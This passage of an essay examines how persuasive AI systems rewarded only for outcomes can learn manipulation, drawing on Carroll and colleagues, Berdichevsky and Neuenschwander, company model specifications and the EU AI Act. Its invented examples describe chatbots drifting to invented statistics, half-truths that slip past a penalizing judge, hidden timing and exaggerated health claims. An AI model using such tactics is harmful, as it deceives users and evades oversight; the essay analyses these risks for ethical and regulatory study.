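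These differences make the selection argument's conditions easier to meet, because an unacceptable tactic doesn't have to work best on average to be selected. If guilt works best on one person in ten, a system that adapts to individuals will tend to use guilt on that person, even though honest evidence appears to work better on average.

### Profiles that serve any purpose

Kaptein and van Halteren call a user's set of estimates a *persuasion profile*, a term from Kaptein's earlier work with Eckles. A persuasion profile has more uses than an ordinary record of preferences because it records which tactics work on a person, and the same tactics can serve many ends. A music service's record of a listener's taste is useful mainly for recommending music. But if a fitness company learns that a customer usually defers to experts, that knowledge would also be valuable to a bank or a political campaign.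 The customer agreed to coaching about exercise and may never have considered the other uses.

Companion chatbots make this easy to imagine, because they learn about their users over months of conversation. Burtell and Woodside suggest that a virtual partner, asked what to have for dinner, might name a restaurant that pays for the mention. It could also ask what the user thought of a televised debate and steer the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. Reviewers who approved the chatbot as a companion would have missed both uses.

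Persuasion profiles also tend to work better when they are kept secret. A music service loses little by explaining that it recommended a song because the listener liked a similar one, but a fitness service that wrote "we are quoting an expert because experts usually work on you" would probably spoil the effect. A system that tried messages with and without an explanation and kept whichever worked better would therefore be likely to stop including explanations. The fitness trial did not test this prediction.

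### Manipulation that nobody intended

Whether this kind of selection counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers wrote most definitions with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines what the word could mean when a system manipulates people without its designers intending it to. It identifies four criteria in existing definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

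A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it increases the reward in training. It has an incentive to influence people if its actions can change them in a way that increases that reward. A video site rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to steer people into a very long series, because those who have already spent hours on it are reluctant to abandon it. A system may still fail to act on an incentive if it has too little data or training. A language model can also manipulate without an incentive, because it can pick up manipulative phrases from the novels and websites it learned from. Removing a persuasive goal therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable tactics.

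Carroll and colleagues attribute *intent* to a system if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective. This does not require the system to have a mind, and they insist that it does not excuse the system's designers. The criterion is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative message that a system sends once while trying things at random. They also discuss a definition by Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

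The fitness program arguably met all of these conditions for uploads. It had seven messages to choose from, a record of uploads, a predicted success rate for each kind of message, and a score that rose with each success. If so, the conditions for this kind of intent are very easy to meet. A program could meet them while sending a lie, even if nothing in the program distinguished lies from other messages.

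*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person is aware but doesn't agree. The coercion label seems wrong for many appeals to guilt. A donor who reads "You can afford coffee, but not this?" can see what the chatbot is trying to do, resent it, and still close the window. Under the definition that Carroll and colleagues quote, coercion must leave the person only one acceptable choice, so this appeal doesn't qualify. Unacceptable tactics can be open, and a reward based only on outcomes can favour those too.

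Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is often unclear. People's beliefs change anyway, and a news service that keeps its readers informed changes them for the better. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a program that teaches students maths by choosing the order of their exercises.

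The selection argument directly supports only one of the four criteria, the one about incentives, and only where an unacceptable tactic scores higher. Showing that a particular system acts on the incentive requires evidence about that system. Carroll and colleagues point out that social media companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings. This would be expected if the ranking systems had learned to favour such posts, though supply and demand among publishers may also be part of the cause. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the people who rated their answers in training preferred a confident tone. Experiments that train a model to persuade and then inspect its tactics test more directly whether a system acts on the incentive.

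The search for manipulative strategies can also happen outside the program. Carroll and colleagues note that a company may repeatedly retrain and adjust a simple system that optimizes only for short-term clicks. If the company keeps the versions that earn the most, it may select manipulative strategies that no single round of training was designed to find. An engineer who checked only the program's reward could miss this.

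### An invented example

Suppose a charity's chatbot can use one of four messages to convince people that donating is worthwhile. Honest evidence moves the average person 6 points on a 100-point scale, an appeal to guilt 7, a half-truth 8 and an invented statistic 9. If the chatbot is rewarded only for how far it moves people, the invented statistic earns the highest reward.

The designers then add a penalty of 5 points for each unacceptable tactic that a judge detects. The average penalty for using such a tactic is therefore 5 points times its chance of detection.

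| Message | Belief shift | Chance of detection | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Appeal to guilt | 7 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Half-truth | 8 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Invented statistic | 9 | 0.8 | 5 |

With the penalty, the half-truth now scores higher, so the chatbot switches from a tactic that the judge usually catches to one that it usually misses. The designers might not notice, because the share of messages that the judge flags for an unacceptable tactic has fallen from 80% to 20%, even though every message still uses one.

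Half-truths are hard to catch by checking facts alone, because every statement in them can be true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend from flying and so talks about real, recent plane crashes.

A better judge can solve the problem. If it catches the half-truth 60% of the time, the score for the half-truth falls to 8 − 5 × 0.6 = 5, below the 6 for honest evidence. In general, an unacceptable tactic scores higher than honest evidence when its extra effect is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The half-truth moves people 2 points further than honest evidence, so with a penalty of 5 the judge has to catch it more than 40% of the time.

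The designers could instead keep the original judge and raise the penalty, which would have to be more than 10 because the judge catches the half-truth only one time in five. But real judges also flag honest evidence by mistake. If this one did so 10% of the time, the penalty would have to be more than 20. If it flagged honest evidence as often as the half-truth, no penalty would be large enough. Mistakes on this scale are realistic for subtle messages, since the judge used by Akbulut and colleagues did badly on borderline cases.

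### Whether honest tactics work as well

The simplest reply is that unacceptable tactics don't score higher. If honest evidence moved people 10 points in the example, the chatbot would use it even without a penalty. The fitness trial gives this reply a little support, because the plain reminder did about as well as the messages that used psychological principles, even though people in an earlier test had rated it the least motivating. However, the other messages were mild, and none was a lie.

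The reply works only if honest tactics persuade as well as the best unacceptable tactic that the search can find. A study might find that honest and deceptive messages are equally persuasive on average, while the most persuasive individual messages are all deceptive. A system that searches thoroughly would then choose the deceptive ones. If the system adapts to individuals, honest tactics also have to work well with each kind of person.

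If an honest message and a manipulative one persuade equally well, a reward based only on outcomes does not favor the honest one. Honest messages are also less likely to match manipulative ones when the cause is bad. A charity that spends its money well has honest evidence to offer, but a chatbot collecting for a worthless charity has very little, so its best honest message will probably be poor.

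### Limiting the means outright

Designers can also forbid a tactic instead of penalizing it. The fitness program could send only the seven messages that people had written for it, so it could not have invented a statistic no matter how long it learned. Carroll and colleagues describe restricting a system's possible actions as one way to remove an incentive, and distinguish this from heavily penalizing influence.

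A filter that blocks bad messages after the system has written them is a weaker limit than it looks. In the invented example, suppose the charity blocks everything the original judge flags. If people then receive no message, the half-truth still moves them 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 points on average, more than the 6 points from honest evidence. If the chatbot may send honest evidence in place of a blocked message, the average rises to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. With the better judge, that average is 6.8, which is still higher than for honest evidence alone because a blocked attempt carries no penalty.

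An outright limit therefore works best if it applies before the search begins. This requires that someone can specify in advance what the system may say, and that the permitted material is safe in every combination. A list of seven reminders easily meets that standard. A chatbot that may choose freely among thousands of true facts is much harder to limit this way, because it can mislead people by what it leaves out.

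Designers could also rule out one way of reaching the goal without restricting the system's wording. Carroll and colleagues describe training methods that ignore a system's effects on chosen parts of a person's state. A quit-smoking chatbot could earn reward for correcting a smoker's beliefs about the risks, while its training treated the smoker's mood as something that messages cannot change. Frightening the smoker would then earn no extra reward. But the designers would have to separate beliefs from moods, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw such boundaries cleanly. A smoker who understands the risks for the first time may well, with good reason, be frightened by them.

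The law can also limit the tactics a system uses. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban as covering "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even when there is no intention to manipulate, so it can cover a system that starts manipulating people by itself, despite the word "purposefully".

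Willis, in *Deception by Design*, argues that digital design will produce deception unless the law restrains it. The law can do so only if someone can find the violations, and Willis sees practical obstacles to enforcement, which Carroll and colleagues summarise. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement, but this test works poorly when a company aims each advertisement at one individual at one moment of the day. Such a company may also produce more versions than it can monitor, or even recover later.

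### Persuaders with a reputation

A persuader that talks to the same people repeatedly risks losing future influence if it lies. In the invented example, a lie moves people 3 points more than honest evidence does. Suppose that anyone who discovers the lie ignores the chatbot from then on, and that each later conversation would otherwise have moved them 6 points. With one more conversation to come, the lie is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. With five more, the chance must be below 10%. A charity that hopes to keep its donors for years would therefore do better to tell the truth, even for purely selfish reasons.

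This reply works only if the score includes later conversations, because a system rewarded only for one conversation loses nothing when people leave afterwards. People must also be able to discover the deception, connect it with the persuader, and go elsewhere. These conditions often hold for a large fraud by a well-known company, but they are less likely to hold for a half-truth or for a chatbot whose owner can relaunch it under another name.

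A system may also learn from repeated contact to vary its tactics without making them more honest. In the fitness trial, responsiveness fell faster among users who kept getting authority messages than among users of the adaptive program. The first group had not found the service to be lying, and may just have tired of hearing from experts.

Counting later conversations also creates new opportunities for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but might over many. They report that platforms became interested in long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, and warn that this slower manipulation would probably be harder to detect. A user who returns every day raises a long-term score whether they trust the service or can't stop using it.

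One way to tell these users apart is to ask them what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and take the answer into account in its recommendations. Asking in advance gives the system less opportunity to shape the answer. But Meta would lose money by acting on the answers of people who want to use Facebook less.

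## The view that designers, not machines, answer for the tactics

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) argue in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* that the people who make and buy a persuasive machine are responsible for its goals, methods and effects. When people gamble away their savings on a slot machine, for example, the machine is not at fault. The gamblers share responsibility for choosing to play, just as they would if a person had talked them into it.

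The argument is that a person deserves blame for a lie because they intended to deceive and could have done otherwise, and Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander held that computers had shown no capacity for intentions or choices of their own. In their view, a computer that displays illegal pictures is not depraved, because it has no sense of what is appropriate beyond its instructions. Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans apply the same reasoning to chatbots in *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots*. If this reasoning is right, asking whether a fundraising chatbot knows that guilt-tripping is wrong distracts from whoever decided to reward it for donations.

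Another argument, a practical one, is that a machine cannot pay compensation or lose a professional licence, so a company that blames its algorithm is blaming something that cannot be penalised. Sarkadi and colleagues found that blame dropped slightly when a machine did the deceiving, which suggests that this excuse might sometimes work.

The premise that computers cannot form intentions is weaker now than it was in 1999, and Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander qualified it with "to date". Current systems choose among messages and plan several steps ahead, which some researchers count as a minimal kind of intention. But the conclusion that designers are responsible doesn't depend on this premise. In another of the 1999 examples, Brian persuades Fannie to murder Jeff, and both are responsible. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander follow the ethicist Kenneth Andersen in holding that each party to an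 act of persuasion is fully accountable for the outcome, so Fannie's guilt does not reduce Brian's. By the same reasoning, a designer would remain responsible even if the machine became a moral agent.

The view is less convincing as a reason to stop asking what machines can do. To prevent lies, a designer responsible for a chatbot's tactics still needs to know whether it can tell acceptable tactics from unacceptable ones, just as an engineer responsible for a car's brakes needs to test them.

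### Intended, predictable and unpredictable outcomes

In their 1999 article, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander examine an act of persuasion by its motives, methods and outcomes. Three people might urge a stranger to eat more fruit, one out of kindness, one to help the family farm, and one hoping the stranger will eat something rotten. Their intent is the same but their motives differ, and only the third motive is clearly bad. Methods need separate scrutiny, because they suggest that someone who promotes fruit by "playing on exaggerated fears" may be acting unethically even with a laudable motive. Cases like this trouble designers today.

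For outcomes, they set out what the designer deserves in each case:

| Outcome | If it is ethical | If it is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

If the stranger dies of an allergy to kumquats, the persuader is not responsible, because few people have that allergy, but would be if it were common. The scheme is deliberately lopsided, in that designers get no credit for good side effects but are blamed for bad ones they could have predicted.

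Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander expect designers to work at predicting outcomes. They discuss a doll that cries like a real infant, meant to put teenagers off early parenthood. It might cry all night before an important exam, or a teenager might enjoy carrying it around and want a real baby. They consider both outcomes predictable and suggest an emergency off switch or teacher supervision. They add that reasonable prediction requires significant testing with users.

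### The eight principles

Their rules for designers, in paraphrase, are:

1. The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical without the technology, and without any persuasion.
2. The motives must be ones that would be acceptable behind ordinary persuasion.
3. Creators must consider, and take responsibility for, all reasonably predictable outcomes.
4. The technology must respect users' privacy at least as much as its creators respect their own.
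5. Technology that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
6. Creators should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Creators should never seek to persuade anyone of something that they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

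The rule against misinforming has no exceptions. People watch a car salesman for signs of lying, but they don't expect deliberately false readings from a measuring device and have no instinct for catching them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that tells a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to protect her from an eating disorder. They object that she may discover the truth and then distrust all persuasive technology. That is a good reason not to tell lies that are likely to be discovered, but a poor one against a lie that nobody will ever check. Objecting that the scale treats her as someone to be steered would cover both cases, because that objection applies whether or not she finds out.

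The paper also treats its principles as risk factors, so a design becomes more suspect with each one it breaks. Breaking any one principle calls for closer scrutiny but does not necessarily make the technology unethical. In one example, a father who smokes a pack a day designs a technology to persuade his teenage son to stop smoking. The father would not consent to being persuaded himself, so he appears to break the last principle, but the paper does not condemn him, partly because he is addicted. This leniency is sensible in the father's case, but it also allows a designer to argue that breaking one principle, even the one against misinforming, is justified if it saves lives.

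### A stop-smoking assistant that learns to exaggerate

Suppose a clinic commissions a chatbot to help people quit smoking. The developers supply accurate medical facts and reward the chatbot for each user who reports, a month later, that they have quit. Messages that overstate the danger lead slightly more users to quit, so training makes such messages more common. After some months, the chatbot is telling people who smoke five cigarettes a day that most smokers like them are dead by fifty, a claim that nobody at the clinic wrote or would have approved.

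Most of the principles reveal no problem. Giving up smoking is a good outcome, and the clinic's motives are good. The privacy rules would matter if the clinic gave an insurer its records of who frightens easily, but it doesn't. The false claim clearly breaks the rule against misinforming, which counts in favour of having such a rule. However, the rule doesn't include a way to stop a system from learning the claim, and it may not cover a subtler version of the same tactic, since the chatbot could describe real smokers but mention only those who died young.

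The duty to disclose should guard against that version, because a smoker who knew how the clinic's chatbot picked its stories could discount them. But the developers could claim the exception in good faith, since the goal is ethical and a chatbot that explained "these cases are unusual, and you are seeing them because they frighten people" would probably persuade fewer smokers. The exception favours the tactics that most need scrutiny, because developers need it only for methods that work less well when disclosed.

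A stricter reading would help by counting a goal as "otherwise ethical" only when the methods are acceptable too. The developers could not then use the value of quitting to excuse a hidden tactic. They would first have to show that the tactic was acceptable on other grounds, such as the user's earlier agreement to it.

Disclosure can also come after the conversation. Al Anaissy and colleagues propose that a persuasive chatbot finish by showing the user a diagram of the arguments. The diagram would show which arguments support or attack each other, where each came from, whether the user or the chatbot made it, and which persuasive methods the chatbot used. The user could then say whether the arguments seemed ethical. A smoker would at least learn that the death-by-fifty claim had no source. The proposal suits chatbots that draw on a stored network of arguments, because a designer can label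 every item in advance. If a system writes its own sentences, somebody has to recognise a learned exaggeration before the diagram can label it.

Al Anaissy and colleagues also expect openness to increase trust and so make persuasion more effective, in which case the exception would rarely be needed. The results of experiments on disclosure are more complicated.

### The designer's consent and the user's

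The golden rule gives the developers even less guidance. A developer who has never smoked can consent wholeheartedly to being persuaded not to smoke, because he has nothing to give up. He is also consenting to the goal, when the smoker objects to the tactics used to reach it.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander support the rule with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would accept if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. Behind this "veil of ignorance", the developers would have to consider that they might be a smoker with an anxiety disorder, or one who quits for a week, fails, and now believes they will be dead by fifty. This improves on asking what the developers themselves would put up with, but they still have to imagine other people's reactions, and experiments by Kaptein and others on persuasive messages suggest that those reactions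 vary a great deal.

Asking users is more reliable, though they have to consent to the tactic as well as the goal. Someone who installs a stop-smoking assistant has agreed to be persuaded to stop. Some smokers might also ask the assistant to frighten them, and it could reasonably do so with accurate, graphic descriptions. Agreeing to false figures is harder to make sense of, because smokers who know the figures are inflated will be less afraid of them, so the exaggeration works best on people who haven't agreed to it.

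### Whether the developers could have foreseen it

The outcome scheme was written for designers who chose their machine's methods. Judged only by the outcome they intended, the clinic's developers are praiseworthy, since they wanted people to stop smoking and people did. But the assessment must also cover the exaggeration, which is better treated as an unintended outcome of their decision to reward only quitting. Because the exaggeration is unethical, whether the developers are at fault depends on whether it was reasonably predictable.

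In 1999, manipulation that a program's designers did not intend might not have been a serious possibility. By 2012, Kaptein and van Halteren had published a trial of a program that chose its messages by their results, though people had written all the messages. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues warned that nobody could rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Google DeepMind (2026) has since added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks in its models. That category concerns people who misuse a model to change others' beliefs, so it is weaker evidence about unintended manipulation, but it shows that a leading developer treats manipulation by chatbots as a serious possibility.

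None of this predicted a false claim about dying by fifty, but developers can be at fault without being able to predict the specific failure. The owner of a dog that has bitten several people can't predict whom it will bite next, and is still at fault for letting it loose. The clinic's developers could predict that a system rewarded only for results may use whatever gets them, including exaggeration. Since the published warnings, a competent developer of such a system should expect this and look for it.

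A team should also not be excused because it never read the warnings. "Reasonably predictable" describes what a careful designer would have known, and the 1999 article's call for user testing means that designers cannot protect themselves by not checking. A developer has a real excuse if they read a few hundred transcripts, checked them against the medical facts and still missed a rare half-truth, but not if they measured only the number of quitters.

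The fact that training produced a tactic also stops being an excuse once those running the system know about it. Suppose an engineer notices the false claim in the chatbot's records in March, and the clinic leaves the system running until June because it is getting good results. From March onwards, the clinic has knowingly allowed the tactic.

Several parties may share the fault. One company makes the language model, another turns it into an assistant, and the clinic sets the goal and pays for results. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander argue that a programmer is more accountable for a persuasive program than a painter is for a billboard, because the program acts on people by itself, and that programmers should never behave like mercenaries. If accountability does not shrink when more people share it, none of these parties can excuse itself by blaming the others. But they control different things.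 The model's maker may never see the clinic's conversations, and the clinic may not know how the developers calculated the reward.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

The clinic's case also raises a dispute about what "manipulation" means. Carroll and colleagues quote Susser and others, who define it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. If only people have intentions, and nobody at the clinic intended the exaggeration, then nobody manipulated the smokers. They received false information from a faulty product, as they might from a misprinted leaflet.

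This view has some merit. Calling someone a manipulator is an accusation, and it doesn't fit many of the things that affect people's choices non-rationally. Warm weather, for example, makes some people more generous without manipulating them.

The exaggeration differs from a misprint, however, because training made it more frequent when it worked and would have made it rarer if it had stopped working. Some definitions of intent are designed to capture this difference without assuming that a machine has a mind. Under one, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it performs the action, had alternatives, and estimated that none of them would have better results. Researchers can't easily apply this definition to a language model because they can't simply read off its estimates. A method by Kenton and others instead examines whether a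 system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The developers of the clinic's chatbot could retrain a copy on simulated smokers who respond only to accurate figures. If the exaggeration disappeared, that would be good evidence that its effect on people had been sustaining it.

Two other accounts require less, and neither needs the machine to have a guilty mind. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve an aim and are reckless about how. This fits the developers well, because they had an aim and built a reward that did not depend on the means. Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. That description also fits the developers, and it can apply to the chatbot as well.

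Some definitions of deception don't require intent. El-Sayed and colleagues cite one by Park and others, which says an AI system deceives people if it systematically gives them false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than truth. The chatbot clearly meets this definition, since it repeatedly causes a false belief and its reward depends on quitting. Under the stricter definition, which requires deception to be deliberate, the same conversations are not deceptive until somebody notices the claim and lets it continue.

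For machines, the case for dropping the strict intent requirement seems stronger than the case for keeping it. The smoker has the same false belief and fear whatever anyone intended, and a definition that requires a knowing manipulator would benefit companies that avoid finding out what their systems do. The concern about unfair accusations is real, but judging the chatbot's method separately from the developers' blame can address it. A transcript and the medical facts can show whether the method bypassed or misled the smoker's reasoning. How much blame the developers deserve depends on what they knew and how carefully they checked.

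### What the developers' own rules say

Large AI companies now publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Rules at the "root" level rank highest and bind everyone, followed by OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 include some on teenagers, false premises and the model's description of its own abilities, but none to the rules on manipulation.

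OpenAI promises not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The *Model Spec* also says that a model must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. A root-level rule forbids the model from pursuing extra goals such as revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved answer is that the free plan may serve them well. The model may persuade users who ask for it, so a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." should get an argument.

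The goal of the clinic's assistant is the developer's, so the ban on the model having its own agenda might not apply, but the rule against lying does. That rule forbids false statements, even kind ones, and withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. For example, the model should not assure a man who cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him.

But the rule against lying is only a default, which a developer can override by explicitly instructing the model otherwise. In an example that OpenAI approves, a developer builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep the model secret, so Fred tells a user who asks whether it runs on GPT-4 that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that using the model to mislead people may break its usage policies, and that it can act against the accounts of developers who break them. This fits the view that people answer for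 the tactics, since the model obeys and the developer faces the consequences. Its weakness is that the user may already have been misled before anyone enforces the policy.

The override has to be explicit, which is a useful limit. A clinic that tells the model to get people to stop smoking has not given it permission to lie. Someone would have to write that permission down, and would then be easy to hold responsible. The limit helps less if the developers train the model further on quitting rates, because they can then teach it to exaggerate without writing an instruction to do so.

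Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written for the company's model, Claude, treats avoiding manipulation as part of honesty. It says Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A business that builds on Claude can narrow what it helps with, but cannot have it manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. The document also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test is almost the opposite of the 1999 exception, under which the need for secrecy could count as a reason to allow a tactic.

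The two companies also differ in method. Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main writers, generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail in situations that nobody anticipated. They worry that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Judgement could help with the clinic's half-truth, which isn't on any list of forbidden sentences. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that rules make violations easier to identify, which matters to anyone trying to show that a company's model misbehaved.

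Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticises Anthropic for explaining little about how it uses the constitution to train Claude. This gap is serious for tactics a model learns in training, because if a reward favours exaggeration, a document that forbids it helps only to the extent that training enforces the document.

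### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies to people and companies. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

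The clinic's assistant meets the first condition, and both the developers and the clinic could be liable. Whether it meets the second is more arguable, because the word "purposefully" appears in it and nobody set out to deceive. But the third condition includes the word "effect", which would mean little if only deliberate distortion counted. This supports the Future of Privacy Forum's reading that the ban doesn't require an intention to distort behaviour. A smoker who quits because of an invented figure has plausibly had their behaviour distorted, even though quitting is better for them.

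*Recital 29* of the Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, says that one may not be able to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control, which the company could not reasonably have foreseen. The clinic's developers would struggle to use this defence, because they wrote the reward that caused the distortion. The recital adds that a company need not have intended the harm.

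It also protects lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent, and does not treat common, lawful practices such as advertising as harmful manipulation in themselves. Patients who agreed to treatment by a chatbot would not thereby have agreed to be given false statistics, so a clinic could not rely on their consent to bring that tactic under the medical exception.

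The last condition, significant harm, probably protects the clinic, since most of its users are healthier for having stopped smoking. The ban could apply if the same false claim drove an anxious user to a breakdown and the developers could see that this was likely. Whether the Act bans the claim can therefore depend on actual or likely harm to the reader, whereas the 1999 principles' bar on misinforming covers it in both cases.

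## The view that automated persuasion can wrong people even when its tactics are acceptable

If the clinic corrected its chatbot to give smokers only accurate figures, its tactics would be acceptable by almost any standard. Some philosophers think such a system can still wrong the people it talks to. Their arguments are easiest to judge in a case like this, where the system doesn't lie to, frighten or flatter anyone.

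Suppose a country is about to vote on whether to require measles vaccination for children starting school. The law would save lives, and a medical charity runs a chatbot that argues for it to two million voters. The chatbot makes only true statements, is polite, and stops when asked. But it doesn't volunteer the arguments against compulsion, such as parents' freedom to decide or the risk that fines will harden their opposition.

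Many writers on manipulation would approve of these methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, contrasts rational persuasion of this kind with manipulation. Anyone who objects to the charity's chatbot has to object to something other than its tactics.

### Influence that people cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, object to hidden influence. They hold that people should direct their own lives, which requires being able to think through their choices and recognise their reasons as their own. Covertly exploiting a weakness in someone's decision-making interferes with both abilities. The harm lies in the process, so it remains even when the manipulator is kind and the person ends up better off. They compare the manipulated person to someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, and who is pleased but suspicious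 about the cause. They accept that a greater benefit, such as saving a life, can sometimes justify the harm.

On their account, openly giving people reasons is almost always acceptable, so they would not object to the charity's arguments themselves, but they might object to how the charity delivers them. An advertisement with a doctor's contact details is normally harmless, but they would condemn a psychiatrist who showed one to people with suspected depression only at the hours when those people felt worst. Similarly, if the charity's chatbot learned that one mother agrees most readily when she is tired, it might start writing to her at ten in the evening. A reviewer who read the transcript would find only true and courteous sentences.

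A human salesman could also exploit a customer's tiredness, so the wrong does not depend on a machine. Susser and colleagues think information technology makes such exploitation much easier because it records people's weaknesses in detail, adapts to each person as they use it, and goes unnoticed once they are used to it.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need experiments to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This is a fair challenge to the claim that hidden influence always reduces autonomy. But the tired mother could reasonably resent the timing of the messages even if she had remained autonomous.

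### Good reasons that still wrong someone

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that giving someone good reasons can itself be wrong. They define rational persuasion strictly, so that critics cannot dismiss their examples as manipulation. The persuader must intentionally bring someone to adopt an attitude, use only reasons to do it, and succeed because the person recognises those reasons. Each reason must be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, and the persuader must state it explicitly.

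They then list five features that plausibly make other kinds of influence wrong:

- interfering with someone's autonomy
- leading them into a mistake
- treating them as less than an equal
- harming them
- lacking the standing to intervene

Rational persuasion with any of these features is wrong too, they argue, unless something more important outweighs it.

One of their examples is a half-truth. Daphne knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants Charles to think it is open, so she tells him, truthfully, that it normally opens at this time. A list of forbidden tactics that includes deception already covers what she does.

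Mitchell and Douglas discuss an example from the philosopher Claudia Mills that is more troublesome for designers. A politician talks about jobs to conservative voters and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, and leaves out whatever would lose him votes with each. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses topics for their effect on votes, even when the audience cares just as much about the ones he omits.

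The charity's chatbot could do the same with the proposed fines, mentioning them to voters who like strict enforcement and leaving them out for voters who don't. Both groups would hear only true reasons, but the second would get a misleading picture of the law. El-Sayed and colleagues ranked personalisation lowest for risk of process harm, so a designer who relied on their ranking might not look for this problem.

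In Mitchell and Douglas's other example, Bertha has just discovered an unplanned pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, gives her excellent reasons for one option before Bertha has had time to think. Alice has intruded because it wasn't her place to offer reasons, however good. This objection has little force in a referendum, since any citizen may argue about a law that will bind everyone. It would have more force if the chatbot went on, unasked, to argue about whether a particular mother should vaccinate her son.

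People can commit all of these wrongs without a machine. The definition requires a persuader with intentions, so in the measles case the charity would be the wrongdoer. Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether software can wrong people by itself. They argue that the online world makes such wrongs more common or more serious, because evidence for almost any view is easy to find there and algorithms can deliver it to the people most likely to respond.

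### Persuaders who know more

The charity's chatbot also has far more information than most voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much a similar advantage matters. They had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters raised agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by about 13.

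The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information. The systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4).

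These results suggest that much of the advantage comes from the amount of information. A voter may understand every claim about measles complications but have no time to check any before the next reply.

A speaker can know more than the listener without wronging her, as a doctor does when explaining a diagnosis. But the doctor has a duty to the patient, while the charity is trying to win a vote. A voter who knows little about the subject can't tell which arguments the charity has chosen to leave out, so she depends on the charity to mention them. The charity may also know a great deal about her, while she knows almost nothing about how it chose its messages. Human experts can take advantage of people in the same way, but they usually have to acquire the expertise first, whereas a campaign can buy it by using a language model.

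### Two million conversations

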